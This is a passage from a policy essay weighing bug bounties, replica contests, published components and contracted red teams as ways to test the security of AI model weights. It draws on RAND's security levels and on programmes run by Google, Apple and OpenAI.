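### When is secrecy worth more?

Swire's model implies that secrecy does little to protect a public chatbot but can help some of the defences around model weights. An attacker trying to enter a closely watched network may get only a few serious attempts before the defenders notice and change their defences, and may never learn what gave the attack away. A spy agency is also unlikely to share what it learns with other attackers. Under these conditions, a hidden defence can stay useful for a long time.

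Some of RAND's recommendations depend on this kind of secrecy. RAND advises companies that face criminal groups or insiders to set up honeypots, which are decoy systems that hold nothing of value and alert the defenders when someone accesses them. A honeypot is useless against anyone who knows it's a decoy. RAND also advises companies that face state-backed groups to formally designate the sensitive details of their weight security.

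Companies guard weights partly with operating systems, encryption software and other tools that anybody can buy or download, and secrecy does much less for these tools. An attacker can practise on a private copy as often as they like without the target noticing, and Swire expects secrecy to fail in this situation. So it would make sense for a developer to invite attacks on widely available components while hiding how it arranges them and how it watches for intruders.

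A public invitation could also make it harder to monitor the systems around the model weights. Few people should be using those systems, so a security team can investigate every unusual event. If a prize brought in hundreds of strangers, a real intruder could hide among them. Holding the contest on a separate machine avoids this problem.

The risk that a contest will attract attackers to what it tests is probably smaller for weights than for a new classifier, at least where states are concerned, because they already know that the leading models are valuable. But a contest would give them something to study, since an intelligence agency could enter under a false name or approach the winners afterwards. RAND points out that recruiters for a foreign state can pose as business partners, for example, or as campaigners whose aims the recruit shares. A published list of winners would help them choose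 whom to approach.

### Where does outside testing fit in RAND's security levels?

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers a system should be able to stop. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. The table shows the testing RAND adds at each level and the number of independent security layers it recommends.

| Level | Attackers the system should usually stop | Testing that RAND adds at this level | Independent layers |
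|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Reviews by the company's own staff | None specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Bug bounties and mandatory outside reviews | None specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A well-funded elite outside team with access to the design and code; tests of insider threats and of buildings | Two |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Attempts to extract the company's own weights, both by hand and automatically; testers with experience of intelligence agencies | Four |
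| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A continuing search for serious unknown flaws | Eight |

RAND's study introduces bug bounties at its second security level, which it doesn't expect to stop insiders, let alone states. From the third level upwards, the important new tests are ones a company would commission from people it chooses. A RAND newsletter about the study gives similar priorities for immediate action: reducing the number of people with access to the weights, setting up programmes against insider threats, and having outside red teams imitate the relevant attackers.

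Each level in RAND's scheme adds to the ones below it, so a company at the fourth level still runs the bug bounty from the second, even though it keeps the sensitive details of its weight security to itself. The scheme therefore lets a company use both openness and secrecy, each where it helps.

The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels and disagreed more about the higher ones. Some thought the third level was enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded that the fifth level wasn't yet achievable in 2024. Bounties belong to the two lowest levels, so they are least useful against the attackers the experts worry about most.

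The layers make it less risky to invite attacks, because someone who beats one layer in a contest still has to get past the others. If each layer stops 90% of the attackers who reach it, and the layers are independent, one attacker in 100 gets through two layers, one in 10,000 through four, and one in 100 million through eight.

However, such a contest measures only one layer, and the impressive figures for four or eight layers depend on the layers being independent, which they may not be. In HackerOne and Hack The Box's contest, nearly everyone who beat the hardest task had also done well on the others, and an employee with the right access may be able to pass several layers at once. Testing whether the layers are independent requires an exercise that includes them together.

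### Google's test machine

Google's *Virtual Escape; Real Reward* (2024) describes kvmCTF, which comes close to a contest on a replica. The target is KVM, open-source software that lets one physical computer run several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. Someone who controls one virtual machine shouldn't be able to reach the physical computer or the other virtual machines on it. Google uses KVM in its cloud service, where one customer's data could be exposed to another if this isolation failed.

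A contestant reserves a time slot and logs in to a virtual machine, the only one on a physical computer that Google has set aside for the purpose. The contestant then tries to attack the physical computer from inside the virtual machine, using a flaw in KVM that has no public fix. If the attack works, the contestant obtains a flag, which is a piece of data that proves the attack succeeded and the only thing on the computer worth taking.

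When Google launched the programme in June 2024, the rewards depended on how much control the attacker gained.

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Full escape from the virtual machine | $250,000 |
| Writing anywhere in the physical computer's memory | $100,000 |
| Reading anywhere in its memory | $50,000 |
| Writing to a limited part of its memory | $50,000 |
| Making it stop working | $20,000 |
| Reading a limited part of its memory | $10,000 |

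Contestants can also choose a version of the machine with an error detector. The detector produces a flag when it catches certain memory faults, so contestants can prove a partial result without building a complete attack. Paying for partial results makes particular sense in this field because real intruders often combine several flaws that would each achieve little alone.

Google receives the details of a flaw only when everyone else can, after KVM's maintainers have released a fix. This stops Google from gaining a private advantage over other KVM users. A developer guarding weights might find the wait uncomfortable, because it would know from the flag that somebody could get through but wouldn't know how until the fix came out. It could demand immediate disclosure for its private code, but for shared software it would have to weigh its own safety against everyone else's.

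The contest covers one boundary on one machine, with no employees, no passwords to phish and no badly configured neighbouring systems. A developer would learn something about KVM from it and nothing about its own configuration. But the contest exposes nobody's data, and a fix protects every organisation that uses KVM, including AI developers that would never run a contest themselves.

### Apple's published software

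Apple has gone further by giving researchers a copy of a protected AI service to examine at home. The service, Private Cloud Compute, consists of servers that handle AI requests too demanding for a user's device. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company gave auditors and selected researchers early access to its research tools, then opened them to everyone in October 2024.

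The tools run the servers' software, with only minor changes, in a virtual machine on a recent Mac. Researchers can download each release, start it, alter it and have it answer requests using demonstration models. They can also check the public log of releases for consistency. Apple published the source code of some important components and a detailed guide that explains how the design should withstand various attacks.

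The bounty that Apple announced at the same time pays up to $1,000,000 for a remote attack that runs any code with any permissions on the servers. Accessing a user's request data from outside the protected system earns up to $250,000, or up to $150,000 if the attacker starts from a privileged position on the network. Running software that the servers haven't properly attested earns up to $100,000, and finding an accidental disclosure from a configuration mistake earns up to $50,000. Apple's bounty guidelines in mid-2026 still covered Private Cloud Compute but excluded it from two bonuses, one for flaws in test versions and one for flaws in a high-security mode called Lockdown Mode.

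In Swire's terms, Apple has given up keeping the software secret. Anyone, including a hostile state, can now practise attacking a private copy as often as they like. Apple accepts this because its customers would otherwise have to take its privacy promises on trust. A developer that protects its own weights has less reason to do the same, since its customers don't need to verify that protection before using a chatbot. Governments may want to verify it, but the developer can show them its design privately.

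Apple's bounty also weakens the objection that prizes can't deal with insiders, because one of its categories covers flaws that let someone with access to internal interfaces compromise the system. A prize can reward outsiders for working out what a dishonest employee could do. It won't persuade that employee to confess, and it can't show whether anyone on the staff would take a bribe.

A developer could adapt Apple's programme, which protects users' requests, to protect model weights. It could publish the software that controls access to its weights and put a small, worthless model in place of the real one. From the third level upwards, RAND recommends that authorised staff reach the weights only through a narrow interface, with as little code behind it as possible. A small piece of code with one clear purpose would make a good target for a bounty, because researchers could examine all of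 it and the developer could state exactly what counts as a failure.

Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data while a computer is working on it, is another candidate. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was a strategic next step for protecting weights, though it wasn't ready for production use in mid-2024. Inviting attacks on such a system before it holds a valuable model could reveal flaws while they would still do little harm.

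### Do existing bounties cover weights?

Google's bounty for AI products covers model weights, as the Effective Altruism Forum essay noted. Its top reward of $20,000 is less than a tenth of what kvmCTF offered for escaping from a virtual machine with no model on it. The two programmes cover different work, and a single discovery might qualify for more than one of Google's bounties, but the amounts don't seem to reflect what a frontier model is worth.

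OpenAI describes its scope more generally. *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) says the company rewards people who find vulnerabilities in its "infrastructure and products", and on its security page, OpenAI asks for reports of flaws in its systems. Neither mentions weights, but a flaw that brought someone closer to them would presumably count as an infrastructure flaw and could earn the programme's highest reward.

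Naming the weights in the bounty would still be useful, mainly because the company could then say where researchers must stop. Researchers may usually go as far as necessary to prove that a flaw exists. For weights, that could be too far, because the most convincing way to prove that a model can be copied is to copy it. A sensible rule would require researchers to stop and report the flaw well before that point, but the bounty would then leave the last layers of security untested. Those layers matter most if an intruder has already passed the others.

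A bounty on live systems can find weaknesses that a bounty on a replica can't. A replica built from the official design wouldn't contain a forgotten copy of the weights, a test server that nobody switched off, or an account that should have lost its access a year ago. RAND notes that an extra, less well-guarded copy of the weights defeats an otherwise thorough defence. Anthropic's bounties similarly didn't cover the contractor chats that ran without classifiers.

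### OpenAI's hired attackers

OpenAI has mostly used private firms to test its wider infrastructure. In March 2025, it reported that SpecterOps, a security company, was continuously running simulated attacks on OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production systems. These exercises test whether an attacker can get in and whether staff notice the intrusion and respond well. A bounty rarely tests detection, because its participants have permission to be in the system.

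Eighteen months later, three researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI anyway, as CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported in September 2026. The break-in suggests that regular testing by a respected firm can miss what a few outsiders find. It doesn't mean that they could have taken a model, since intruders must get further to reach a company's best-guarded files.

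OpenAI then brought in Hacktron to help assess whether its systems are secure when they interact with outside services, according to a 6 November announcement reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). Testing these connections would be useful for weight security too, since a contest on a replica would miss risks from suppliers, among others.

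Four days before that, OpenAI had announced a separate security sprint with another firm, Cathedral. Cathedral's researchers will work alongside OpenAI's staff, using OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in its defences. Cathedral's chief executive, Gavin Kliger, said the work would include testing fixes.

Checking the fixes could be as valuable as finding more flaws. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* describes an earlier sprint in which more than 250 people used the company's latest cybersecurity models to find and repair vulnerabilities. The company reports how many serious findings its staff marked as complete, but cautions that the count doesn't show that anyone independently verified the repairs.

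OpenAI argues that defenders have two advantages over attackers who use AI. Defenders can give AI agents direct access to their own code, and they can use better models than the freely downloadable ones that many attackers rely on. The advantage of direct access is a good argument for private testing, because a company can show a contracted firm code that it would not release to the public. The advantage in models may be less reliable. Hacktron's researchers used a model from one of OpenAI's leading competitors, so some attackers may have tools about as good as the defenders'.

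Government testers could do some of the testing that private firms can't. OpenAI has had the American government's CAISI red-team the security of its agents and evaluate its models' abilities, though that work concerned products rather than the protection of weights. RAND thinks that reaching the highest security level it defines would probably require help from the national security community, whose members know far more than bounty hunters about how states attack.

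OpenAI handles insiders separately. A company post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* lists programmes against insider risk alongside access controls, monitoring and limits on outgoing data. A contracted red team can test these defences by starting with an ordinary employee's access and seeing how far it gets. RAND recommends such tests from its third security level upwards.

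### Four arrangements compared

A developer could invite attacks on the protections around its model weights in at least four ways. Apple, Google and OpenAI have used versions of the last three, and kvmCTF shows how the first might work. The judgements in the table are inferences from these programmes and from RAND's list of threats. Nobody has tested the four approaches against each other.

| Arrangement | What it could reveal | What it exposes | What it misses |
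|---|---|---|---|
| **A replica with a worthless file as the prize** | Whether skilled outsiders can get through several layers in a row, and whether limits on outgoing data work | Part of the design, and perhaps a method that also works on the real system | Dishonest employees, buildings, suppliers, and mistakes that exist only in the real system |
| **Published components** | Flaws in the code, including what a person with internal access could do | The code itself, to attackers as well as researchers | The way the developer combines the components, bribery, and tampering with hardware or deliveries |
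| **Live systems with strict limits** | Real configuration mistakes and forgotten systems | Systems that hold real data, and a monitoring team that has to sort researchers from intruders | The last layers, because participants must stop early; also insiders, buildings and most suppliers |
| **Vetted firms under contract** | Complete attacks, including ones that begin with an employee's access or a visit to a building | Detailed knowledge of weak points, held by a firm that is itself a supplier | Ideas that the firm's staff don't have, methods that only states have, and suppliers that haven't agreed to a test |

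The replica would be most useful for settling questions on which experts disagree. RAND found that experts sharply disagreed about whether companies should cap how much data can leave the systems holding the weights. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so a cap could make copying them very slow. At ten gigabytes a day, moving two terabytes would take 200 days. Some experts considered such caps extremely useful and easy to accommodate, while others thought they wouldn't work and would badly disrupt legitimate use.

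A contest could help with the first half of that disagreement if the organiser chose the prize file carefully. A short flag, like Google's, proves that somebody reached the file but doesn't test the cap. A worthless file as large as a real model would test both access and the cap. The developer would still have to try a cap on its own staff to learn whether it would disrupt ordinary work.

The main danger of a replica is that, although the file it protects is worthless, the winner learns a method of attack that may also work on the real system. Making the replica less like the real system reduces that danger, but the contest then proves much less. The developer could reduce this trade-off by leaving one real layer out of the replica. If the real system had four independent layers, a contestant who beat the three in the replica would have learned a great deal about the defence but would still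 face a fourth they had never seen. The developer would also keep honeypots and alarms out of the replica, so that nobody could learn to recognise them.

Several developers could instead share one replica built from components they all use, much as Gray Swan tests many companies' models on one platform. The contest would reveal little about any one company's security arrangements, and all of them could fix any flaws that participants found. But they would have to agree on who receives reports of the successful attacks and how quickly. A developer that learned of a flaw a week after its competitors would be worse off than before the contest, because more people would know how to exploit it.

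Hiring vetted firms looks like the best starting point for testing the complete system, since they can test people, buildings and responses as well as software. Publishing components for outsiders to test is a good complement because it draws on a much wider range of researchers without opening the real system to them. A public contest on live systems that hold real weights is the weakest option, because ordinary bounties can already find faults in the outer systems and nobody could safely allow contestants to go much further.

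### How large would the prize have to be?

The rewards that companies offer are tiny compared with the cost of making a frontier model.

| Programme | Top reward | Share of GPT-4's reported training cost ($78 million) | Share of Gemini Ultra's (about $200 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, Private Cloud Compute (2024 figure) | $1,000,000 | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Google, kvmCTF (2024 figure) | $250,000 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
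| OpenAI, security bounty with bonuses (2026) | $172,000 | 0.2% | 0.09% |
| Google, AI products | $20,000 | 0.03% | 0.01% |

A prize has to repay an honest researcher for their time and skill, not match the value of what the defence protects, so these percentages don't show that the prizes are too small. For a company that has spent $78 million on training one model, even a million-dollar prize is a small expense if it leads a researcher to a flaw that could have let someone steal the model's weights.

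The comparison matters more for a dishonest contestant. Suppose they find a method that would also work on the real system, and that the weights would be worth $78 million to them. A $250,000 reward equals the expected gain from a theft with a 0.3% chance of success, and a $1 million reward equals the gain from one with a 1.3% chance. Under these assumptions, no prize that a company is likely to offer would be worth more than the theft.

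The calculation overstates how attractive theft would be to most people, because it ignores the risk of prison and the difficulty of finding a buyer. The cost of training a model is also only a rough guide to what it is worth to a thief. An ordinary criminal might sell it for far less, while a state that wants the model for itself might value it at far more. The result still supports vetting the contestants and leaving a layer out of the replica, because the prize alone wouldn't keep a dishonest winner from using what they learned.

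An unclaimed prize would also be a poor measure of how well the weights are protected. RAND warns against judging security by what an attack would cost on the open market, such as $500,000 for a serious flaw in a web browser. States have already paid for many of their tools and can reuse them, so another attack may cost them very little. If nobody claims $1 million for beating a replica, an honest freelancer probably found the work unprofitable, but an agency that already has the right tool may need to spend far less.

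A contest can use a worthless file in place of real weights, but the know-how behind a model has no such substitute. In their July 2026 study for RAND, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the five security levels to this know-how and identified 44 methods of attack. They point out that a valuable insight can leak through a short conversation or a glance at someone's screen. A contestant can't bring back a flag to prove that they could have obtained such an insight, and a company can hardly offer strangers a prize for getting its engineers to reveal one.
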